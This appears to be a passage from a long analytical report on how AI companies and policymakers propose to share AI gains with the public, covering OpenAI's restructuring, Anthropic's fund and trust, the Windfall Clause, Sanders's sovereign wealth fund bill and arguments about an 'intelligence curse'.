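| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The shares are worth more than the old claim if OpenAI is very successful, but less if it succeeds on a scale no company has ever reached, which is also when the public might most need a share of the gains. If the only possible outcomes were $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion, the old claim would have been worth more on average as long as the chance of the larger outcome was above about 2%.

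This calculation leaves out the warrant, which favours the new arrangement, and the effect of issuing new shares, which reduces the foundation's percentage. It also assumes that OpenAI would have done equally well with the limit in place. OpenAI's best reply is that it would have done worse, because investors were no longer willing to accept the limit, and most of a company that can't raise money may be worth less than a quarter of one that can. That is a reasonable argument for changing the terms, but it doesn't show that 26% was the right share for the foundation. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk made the one outside bid, offering $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, and the board turned it down. That bid is not much help in judging the 26% either, because OpenAI's value rose a great deal between then and October.

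### What two states required

Neither attorney general opposed the final plan, but both attached conditions. The foundation alone can still appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A foundation committee can order the company to reduce a risk and can stop it from releasing a model. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who didn't sit on the company's board. OpenAI must give notice of major changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

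These conditions mostly concern control and safety, not how much the foundation should give away. They may also be weaker than they look. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, believes Altman chose the current board himself (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company also run it. If the conditions make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change them.

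Musk tried to enforce the original promise in court. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, and he argued that its leaders had broken their commitment to run it as a charity. OpenAI answered that Musk had once supported creating a for-profit company and now owned a competitor. Gioino notes that former board members testified that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk, which left the restructuring in place. Under American law, attorneys general rather than donors generally enforce a charity's purpose, and the two with authority over OpenAI had already accepted the new arrangement.

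### What the foundation has given away

After the restructuring, the foundation said it would begin with $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but it set no deadline. Its $41 million in grants for 2025 came to about 0.02% of the $167 billion in equity and share rights it held at the end of that year. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to building up its grantmaking, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips. That is about 0.6% of the same holdings. A private foundation with holdings of that size would generally have to distribute around $8 billion a year.

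The foundation has a fair excuse for starting slowly. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which aren't yet listed, so it can't spend much without finding buyers. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would make selling much easier and slow giving harder to excuse. The foundation does already hold its stake, whereas OpenAI has only proposed a national wealth fund and Musk has only talked of donating SpaceX shares.

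### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, which made 5% worth about $48 billion. The board may also add 2% for "every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

"Every 50% increase" is ambiguous. If each increase is measured from the one before, a tenfold rise contains five steps, at 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 times the baseline, because the sixth would come at 11.4 times. If each increase is half of the original baseline, a tenfold rise contains eighteen steps, because it adds nine times the baseline. The last column below assumes a baseline of $1 trillion.

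| Reading | Steps in a tenfold rise | Fund's share | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step compounds on the last | 5 | 15% | $1.5 trillion |
| Each step is half the baseline | 18 | 41% | $4.1 trillion |
| The board adds nothing | 0 | 5% | $0.5 trillion |

The second reading would give the fund 101% of the company once its value reached 25 times the baseline, so Anthropic probably means the first reading or intends a cap. Which reading is correct matters less than the board's discretion, because the directors could refuse every increase and still keep the promise.

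Under either reading, the fund's share grows with the company's success. OpenAI's old limit also gave the charity a growing share, but only once profits were enormous. Anthropic's fund starts with 5% and increases from there, which is better for recipients if the company follows through.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, which limits what Anthropic has given up so far. If outside shareholders hold 95 of a company's 100 shares and a fund that the company owns holds the other 5, the outside shareholders still own everything, because they own the company and the company owns the fund. They lose something only when the fund gives away its shares or the proceeds from selling them.

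The 5% still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it. The fund's legal form doesn't stop Anthropic from reversing its decision, because the owner of an LLC can ordinarily change its rules, replace its managers, or close it and take back the assets. A contract with someone outside the company or a transfer of the shares to an independent trustee could prevent a reversal. Anthropic told Pollard and Grantham-Philips only that more details of the fund's structure and governance would follow in the coming months.

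Anthropic defends the LLC form as more flexible than a charity. The fund could donate large sums to nonprofits and also pay "specific populations" directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The company has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf agreed that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. But he told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that such payments would be in a "gray area", because it is harder to say how they benefit the public.

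An LLC also doesn't have to disclose as much as a foundation, or distribute 5% of its assets each year. But unlike a donor to a private foundation, Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so in this respect it has less to gain from a promise it doesn't keep.

Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors, who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give. Carnegie had made the same assumption. Buchanan said he wouldn't get too excited "until I see some evidence of what's actually happening".

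### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The company also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of employees take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says the pledges, the matching and the new fund together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

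That total combines promises of very different strength. The founders can withdraw theirs, as Giving Pledge signers can, but nobody can take back shares already transferred to an independent charity.

Anthropic's share structure makes the founders' pledges easier to keep. A founder who gives away shares normally gives away votes too, which is a good reason to delay. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share offering, a company owned by the seven founders holds a special share that has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The founders can therefore give away nearly all their ordinary shares without losing that majority.

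The recipients may get money without influence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. This does the charities no harm while their interests and his agree, and a charity that wants income may not care about votes. But they would have little say in a company decision that lowered the value of their shares.

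### Guardians who can override investors

A promise to put the public first needs somebody who can enforce it when it becomes expensive. Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, examine one way to enforce it in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. A company appoints "mission guardians", directors or trustees who can override investors for the sake of a stated purpose. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have done so: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

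They argue that guardians can hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. In 2021 the independent board that Unilever had accepted when it bought Ben & Jerry's refused to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected but couldn't easily remove the directors. Several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which made the sales the board had tried to end very hard to stop. Fried called the original agreement "an ill-considered arrangement".

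The cost to investors is less certain than the account in Gioino suggests. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week, but that same week the company warned that rising costs would squeeze its profits. The shares fell again in January 2022 after Unilever tried to buy a large consumer health business, a bid many shareholders disliked. The independent board probably caused some of the loss, but nobody can say how much.

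On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Fried thinks the attempt to remove him left OpenAI less safe, because the directors and many of the researchers who cared most about safety have left.

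The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. It lost because OpenAI's value lay in employees who could quit, and many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

The argument rests on just three companies, and guardians make news only when they fail openly. Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years, and in that time the board may well have influenced decisions that nobody outside heard about. OpenAI's legal structure did secure a good deal of money for the public, two years after its guardians failed to remove Altman. The attorneys general could impose conditions in 2025 only because a charity still controlled the company, and without that charity there would have been no foundation to receive 26% of the shares.

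### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, describes how the seven seats on the company's board are filled:

- The trust elects three directors on its own.
- Stockholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes.
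- The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie. A committee of the board has to consent, and the founders will probably control that committee.

The trust therefore elects a majority of the board, but only with the agreement of people close to the founders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust can't dictate the everyday decisions of the directors it chose. If it disagrees with them, it has to go to the trouble of removing them, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

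Fried thought this design better than OpenAI's because, as he described it in June 2026, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and dismiss its directors. He expected the trustees to use their influence in moderation, "because they don't want to be thrown out". In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter as it stood in early October, and presumed that it lay in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't made public.

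The share offering seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can do so together. Anthropic describes a class of employee shares that carries votes only on certain limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to dismiss the guardians now belongs mainly to the people they are supposed to supervise, rather than to the outside investors whom Fried expected to restrain them.

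Employees could use that power for or against the mission. In 2023, when their own shares were at stake, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board meant to guard its mission. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged some of their shares to charity, so they may put more weight on the mission, or at least want those charities to do well.

Anthropic argues in the filing that the trustees have "sufficient independence" to make sure the company balances profit against its purpose, because the trust's share lets them vote as a unit but pays them nothing, and they can't sell it. The trustees also choose their own successors by majority vote, so neither the founders nor the investors decide who replaces them. According to the final prospectus, cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of the five positions was vacant, and trustees serve one-year terms that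 they can renew without limit.

According to the same prospectus, Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, together own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. This makes it less likely that these two large commercial partners could push the trust aside. It doesn't protect the trust from the founders, so the trust's defenders have to rely partly on the founders' sincerity.

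Fried gives the structure some credit but points out that nobody has tested it. He told Gioino that another company might copy it if it holds up for a decade or more, but that he doesn't expect anyone to otherwise. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI to start AI companies, chose not to have guardians.

Even a trust that works perfectly would not guarantee that anybody receives money. It is meant to choose directors who will pursue the company's purpose, which Anthropic gives as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A director could sincerely believe that spending every spare dollar on safety research, or on computers, would best serve this purpose.

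### What binds each promise

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Gadinis told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought he would do with the platform, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that into account.

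The requirement does more to protect directors who want to share gains than to help people who want a share of them. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a worker who lost a job to AI couldn't. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The courts also defer to any informed and disinterested decision by the directors that a sensible person could have made.

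| Promise | What binds it | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limit on returns, 2019 to 2025 | Contract | OpenAI and its investors, if the attorneys general didn't object |
| The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | Ownership, backed by charity law | The foundation, by selling cheaply or accepting a smaller percentage |
| OpenAI's conditions on safety and control | Law, through agreements with two states | The attorneys general, if OpenAI persuades them |
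| The foundation's $25 billion and $1 billion plans | Reputation | The foundation |
| Anthropic's public purpose | Law, but only stockholders can enforce it | Directors, through how they interpret it |
| Anthropic's trust | Ownership of a special share, and contract | The founders and employees together |
| Anthropic's 5% fund | Reputation, until the shares leave the company | Anthropic |
| The founders' 80% pledges | Reputation | Each founder |

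A contract protects only the people who are party to it. OpenAI's limit on investors' returns was set in contracts between the company and its investors, so although it looked like a firm promise to humanity, the public had no contract to enforce once both sides wanted the limit gone. The public kept what it did because a charity was the other owner, and the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to defend the charity's assets. A fund inside a company doesn't have that protection. If Anthropic decided in 2030 to spend its fund's shares on computers, an attorney general would have a much weaker basis for objecting than those two had in 2025. Moving the shares to an independent charity would provide most of the missing protection, but the charity might be unable to pay displaced workers as freely as Anthropic hopes to.

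## Offers and bills to give the public a stake in AI companies

A company can also promise to share before it has much to give. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The money would go to an independent body for the benefit of people everywhere. That body would be a party to the contract, so it could sue if the company didn't pay. The public had no such right to sue under OpenAI's limit on returns.

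### The Windfall Clause

The proposal includes a sample scale, which works like income tax brackets:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. In 2020 only the Saudi state oil company earned enough to owe anything under these rates, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% band.

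Signing early should be cheap because the payment is unlikely and far away. If a company in 2020 saw a 1% chance of owing that $488 billion in 2060, its expected payment would be $4.9 billion, or about $108 million in 2020 when discounted at 10% a year. But if the company later saw a 50% chance of owing the same sum in five years, the promise would cost it about $150 billion. The companies most likely to make a fortune are therefore the least likely to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues considered the project urgent.

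"The Windfall Clause" predicts that companies would sign its pledge to share extremely large profits mainly out of self-interest. Signing might make it easier to recruit researchers, and governments might be less inclined to tax the company heavily or seize its assets. American law lets directors give away a company's money only within reason, so the pledge's low expected cost would help them defend it in court.

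A company can make such a promise at almost no cost and later find that keeping it could take hundreds of billions of dollars. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique by the AI safety researcher, points out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. The $10 trillion figure assumes a clause that takes nearly all the profit. On the sample scale, in a world economy of $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, which would still give it reason to spend heavily on lawyers.

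O'Keefe and colleagues suggested ways to block some of the obvious tricks. The contract could count the profits of subsidiaries, for example, so that moving money between them wouldn't reduce what the company owed. They didn't claim to have closed every loophole. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, warns that a court might award damages instead of making the company keep its promise. If the court valued the promise as of the day of signing, the company in the example might be able to pay about $108 million instead of $488 billion. The student suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something the other side can't buy elsewhere.

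No company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* was meant to examine how the clause would work under different countries' laws, but its author shelved the project in 2023. OpenAI's old limit on investors' returns came closest to a signed clause. OpenAI also helped fund the research by O'Keefe and colleagues.

### OpenAI's wealth fund and Sanders's bill

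On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". It also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and lower taxes on wages, according to Fortune (2026). *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) calls these ideas "early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion. It doesn't commit OpenAI to putting any of its own shares into a fund.

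Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something much more forceful in a speech on 1 June. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that he called for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He argued that AI companies had built their products on knowledge that belongs to humanity.

OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders that week. Sanders told CNBC they had discussed a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump administration reportedly in talks for U.S. government stake in OpenAI*. Roll Call reported that they agreed the public should share in the gains, but that Sanders also wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

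On 5 June President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering government stakes in AI companies, saying that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, connects this to growing anger among Trump's supporters, who feared for their jobs and distrusted the power of a few technology executives. Trump was considering voluntary stakes, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a compulsory tax. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

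Sanders released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million pay a tax in shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that they couldn't use existing shares. They would have to issue new ones, so a company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 to give the public half. Its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

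A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could try to block decisions it thought harmful. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5% would give each American more than $1,000.

That payment looks optimistic. Paying out five per cent of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders admitted that many of them weren't yet profitable. The Alaska fund, which his office cites as a precedent, can sell investments to help pay its dividend.

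Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the bill as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) advised Congress in August. The report doesn't explain why, but the American constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. A court might have to decide whether demanding half of a company's stock is a tax or a seizure. Companies that gave stakes willingly would have little reason to sue, but their deals could be challenged for a different reason. One lawsuit challenges the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel on the grounds that only Congress can authorize the government to become part-owner of a listed company.

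### OpenAI offers 5%

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes. The shares might go into a public fund or into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

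The government had considerable power over OpenAI at the time. Six days earlier, the company had delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. American export controls had just kept two of Anthropic's models switched off for most of June. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating it.

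The talks may have gone no further. As of July, the White House had published no details, according to the Congressional Research Service. In late November the largest pledge to Trump Accounts was worth about $18 billion, so OpenAI can't have pledged its $42.6 billion stake to them by then.

### Musk's shares for children

That $18 billion pledge came from Elon Musk and SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns his AI business. In July SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had promised one share each to about 2 million children. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts* reports that Trump was publicly nudging Musk to do the same. On 19 October, around the time Anthropic announced its own fund, Musk promised a share to every child in America. *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he doubled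 the offer on 25 November, with one share to come from SpaceX and one from Musk personally.

SpaceX will create new shares for its half, so all its shareholders will share the cost. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, calculates that this would reduce each existing owner's stake by about 0.5%. If all 70 million or so accounts received both shares, Musk, who owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, would bear about $13 billion of the cost, or 1.7% of the value of his stake. He would give up almost no control, since the new shares carry few votes and he would still have about 82% of the votes.

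Each child would receive shares worth about $255, but nobody knows how many children will qualify. SpaceX says the shares will go to "currently active" accounts but hasn't said whether these include accounts that families have yet to claim. The government opened more than 60 million accounts automatically, and families claimed fewer than 1% of them in the first week (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*). If only 10 million accounts qualified, the gift would be worth about $2.5 billion.

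Musk has also promised every child another share each year, without saying how this would work. An annual gift would do more for children born later, but it would depend on Musk choosing to give again every year. Shares already in a child's account are much safer if he changes his mind. Families generally can't sell them for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first, so their eventual value depends on SpaceX's share price.

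### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | What the public would get | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A rising share of extreme profits | No company is known to have signed |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A stake in AI growth for every citizen, of no stated size | Still a policy idea |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Half of each large AI company, with votes | Not law, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
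| Government stakes in AI companies | 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps of others | No published terms as of July, and no OpenAI stake pledged to children's accounts by late November |
| Musk's SpaceX offer | Two shares for each qualifying child | SpaceX's shares due in December, Musk's own in June 2027 |

### Did the offers or the pressure come first?

OpenAI began talking about sharing its gains well before Sanders proposed to require it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI first took the idea of a government stake to the White House more than a year before June 2026. Sanders's bill can't have prompted that approach, or the wealth fund proposal in April. But OpenAI was already under other pressure. In spring 2025 it was negotiating with two state attorneys general over its restructuring, and by spring 2026 public anger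 about AI was growing.

Specific amounts came later. The 5% figure became public two weeks after Sanders released his bill, although OpenAI may have mentioned it privately before then. Anthropic's fund and Musk's offer followed in October, when the backlash against AI was stronger. The threat explanation predicts roughly this order, with vague proposals while the danger is distant and specific offers as it gets closer.

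However, fear of the bill alone is a weak explanation. To pay for itself, a 5% gift would have to cut the chance of losing 50% by ten percentage points, and the bill's chance of passing a Republican Congress may have been less than 10%. A company might still worry about a later Congress, or about regulators who could hurt it without a new law.

The timing also had practical reasons. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June, and Anthropic was about to, so recipients could easily value both companies' shares and eventually sell them. In September the Treasury issued rules allowing Trump Accounts to accept gifts of stock, which Lin notes may help explain the recent wave of share pledges. Musk might have waited until October even if nobody had been angry about AI.

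### What the companies might get in return

OpenAI says a government stake would let ordinary people benefit from AI's growth even if they own no shares. Musk gives a similar reason for his gift, writing that giving people stakes in the future economy "is the way". Both may be sincere, and OpenAI's long interest in the idea is slight evidence of its sincerity. But OpenAI could also gain a great deal from having the government as a shareholder.

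In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that the offer would signal to investors that Washington was on OpenAI's side and would help it win contracts. He points to Intel, where the government took a stake and the commerce secretary then reportedly urged other technology companies to consider buying Intel's chips. Mallaby thinks OpenAI needs this kind of help because it is losing money. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, was surprised by the suggestion that OpenAI wanted a backstop, since it seemed to have plenty of access to capital.

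A stake could also make the government a more lenient regulator. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in whether OpenAI could release a model. If delaying a release for safety reasons cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* says that government ownership could protect large companies from new competitors.

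These objections also apply to Sanders's plan, in one respect more strongly. A public that owned half of every large AI company would lose far more from a delay than one that owned 5% of OpenAI, and voters who expected $1,000 a year might punish a commission that put the payment at risk. Sanders answers that the commission would have enough votes to stop a company from doing harm. A 5% stake wouldn't give the government that power, and neither would Musk's gift, which spreads a tiny share of SpaceX's votes among millions of children.

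## Whether the old reasons for sharing hold with advanced AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX made their offers while they still depended on employees who could quit, customers with wages to spend and politicians who had to win elections. In 2025 two groups of writers argued that AI could remove most of that dependence, and with it most of the reasons to share.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil, which lets a government grow rich without help from most of its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which economies, governments and cultures each come to need people less, until people can no longer influence them. Companies and governments could bring this about just by continuing to choose the cheaper or faster option, even if no AI system rebels.

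### The pessimistic argument

Put together, the two accounts rest on five premises:

1. Powerful actors look after ordinary people mainly because they profit from them or could lose power to them.
2. AI will do nearly all paid work, so most people will bring in little profit or tax.
3. AI will also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so strikes and revolts will lose their force.
4. Actors whose income doesn't depend on people tend to neglect them, as many oil governments have.
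5. Competition will stop companies and governments from sharing much out of goodwill, because rivals that share less will overtake them.

If all five hold, the threat, investment and loyalty explanations stop applying at about the same time, leaving only conviction. Drago and Laine think most people would then depend, at best, on charity.

History supports most of the first premise, but PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, is one exception. Drago and Laine themselves give three reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the states' own interests. They expect AI to remove the self-interested reason, increase wealth, and affect moral ideas in complicated ways.

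Nobody knows how much sharing morality and wealth would produce without self-interest, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, every society so far has needed its people. The nearest case may be people who can't work. Rich countries support many of them for decades, which is mildly encouraging, but self-interest may be part of the reason, since pensioners vote and most other voters expect to grow old.

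It's harder to judge whether AI will do nearly all paid work. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain that this is because machines have needed workers. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so as owners bought more hammers, they earned less from each one and workers earned more. If robots could work without people, this effect would end, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners. But if some important jobs still needed people, demand for those people could soar, and labour's share of income might even rise.

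In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy with three kinds of worker. AI replaces some, such as customer service staff, and their wages fall. Others, such as doctors and teachers, work alongside AI, and their wages rise in line with total output. The wages of the engineers who build AI rise faster than output. Many workers would keep some bargaining power in such an economy. But the model assumes that AI can never replace the doctors or the engineers, and Drago and Laine expect that it eventually will.

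Even people who take this prospect seriously aren't certain of it. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guessed roughly a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and two in three before 2125. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or not, uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

The premise about soldiers and police matters most for the threat explanation. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse, especially orders to harm their own communities. AI could detect unrest early and fight without soldiers. In the commitment example, the elite gives nothing when revolt is impossible. Drago and Laine also offer an ancient precedent. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, but iron later armed whole armies, and inequality fell.

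However, a government couldn't automate its army and police overnight. In a democracy, legislators would have to vote for the money, and serving officers could object. AI also needs large data centres, which use local electricity and water. This gives local politicians some leverage, but only as long as they answer to voters. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

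### How far the comparison with oil goes

The "resource curse" is the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial". Oil income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person. By 2010 Oman had cut deaths of young children from 159 per thousand births to 9, and Equatorial Guinea only from 263 to 109.

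The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that whether rulers with independent income provide for their people depends on how they judge the threats to their power. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a rebellion and spent heavily on public services. This weakens the claim that such rulers always neglect their people, but it isn't reassuring about AI, which might remove the threat of rebellion too.

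Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, is a more hopeful case. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, is in a better position than most oil states were. China has no competitive elections to protect its people in the same way.

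AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the problem worse. Because oil runs out, a far-sighted ruler has a reason to educate people for other industries. That reason may be weaker with AI, which doesn't run out and keeps improving. AI may also be harder to tax. Norway can tax oil profits at 78% partly because companies can't move the oil fields, but AI companies can move computing and profits abroad.

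Another difference is that an oil state can sell to foreigners who earn their wages elsewhere. If AI eliminated wages everywhere, no such customers would remain. Drago and Laine reply that AI companies, landowners, energy firms and governments could trade with each other. That is possible, but consumers currently buy about 70% of American output, so those buyers would have to buy far more than they do now to make up for lost consumer spending.

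### Sharing could become very cheap

Even weak goodwill might lead AI's owners to share enough if AI makes them rich enough. Scott Alexander first made this argument half in jest, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He wrote that if a few oligarchs ended up owning the universe, Dario Amodei's pledge to give away 10% of his wealth would still get each reader a moon.

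In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander argued more soberly that if the economy grew a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of the wealth would keep people with no savings as well off as they are now. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

Suppose more modestly that output grows twentyfold and the owners give away 2% of it each year and keep the rest. If output today is 100, it becomes 2,000, and 2% of that is 40, which equals 40% of everything the country produces today. In a country that produces $90,000 per person, roughly the American level, everyone including children would get $36,000 a year in today's money.

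The result depends heavily on how much the economy has grown by the time people lose their wages. The last column is based on the assumption that wages make up 60% of output today.

| Growth in output | A 2% gift, as a share of today's output | Gift needed to replace all of today's wages |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% | 30% |
| Fivefold | 10% | 12% |
| Twentyfold | 40% | 3% |
| Hundredfold | 200% | 0.6% |

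At 10% growth a year, output doubles in about seven years but takes about 31 years to grow twentyfold. The 2% gift would be very small for a worker who lost a job in the seventh year. Jackson and Kanik find a similar pattern. To keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the government must raise the tax rate on the workers who gain most from AI as more wages fall, and can then lower it as the economy grows. If one company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to cover the cost. Alexander accepts that the transition could be very bad for many people and last longer than their savings.

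A twentyfold rise in output might not make everything people need twenty times as plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Housing and food might then become harder to afford, even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

The most serious weakness is that a gift that costs little is also easy to withdraw, as rich countries showed when they cut foreign aid in 2025. But cancelling a 2% gift would make the owners only about 2% richer, so even a modest penalty might keep the payments going if somebody could impose it. Without a penalty, the payments would last only until the owners preferred to spend the money on something else.

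Families that lived on the payment would also have good reason not to annoy whoever controlled it. An equal payment like Alaska's would make it harder to single out critics, but a government could still threaten to cut everyone's payment.

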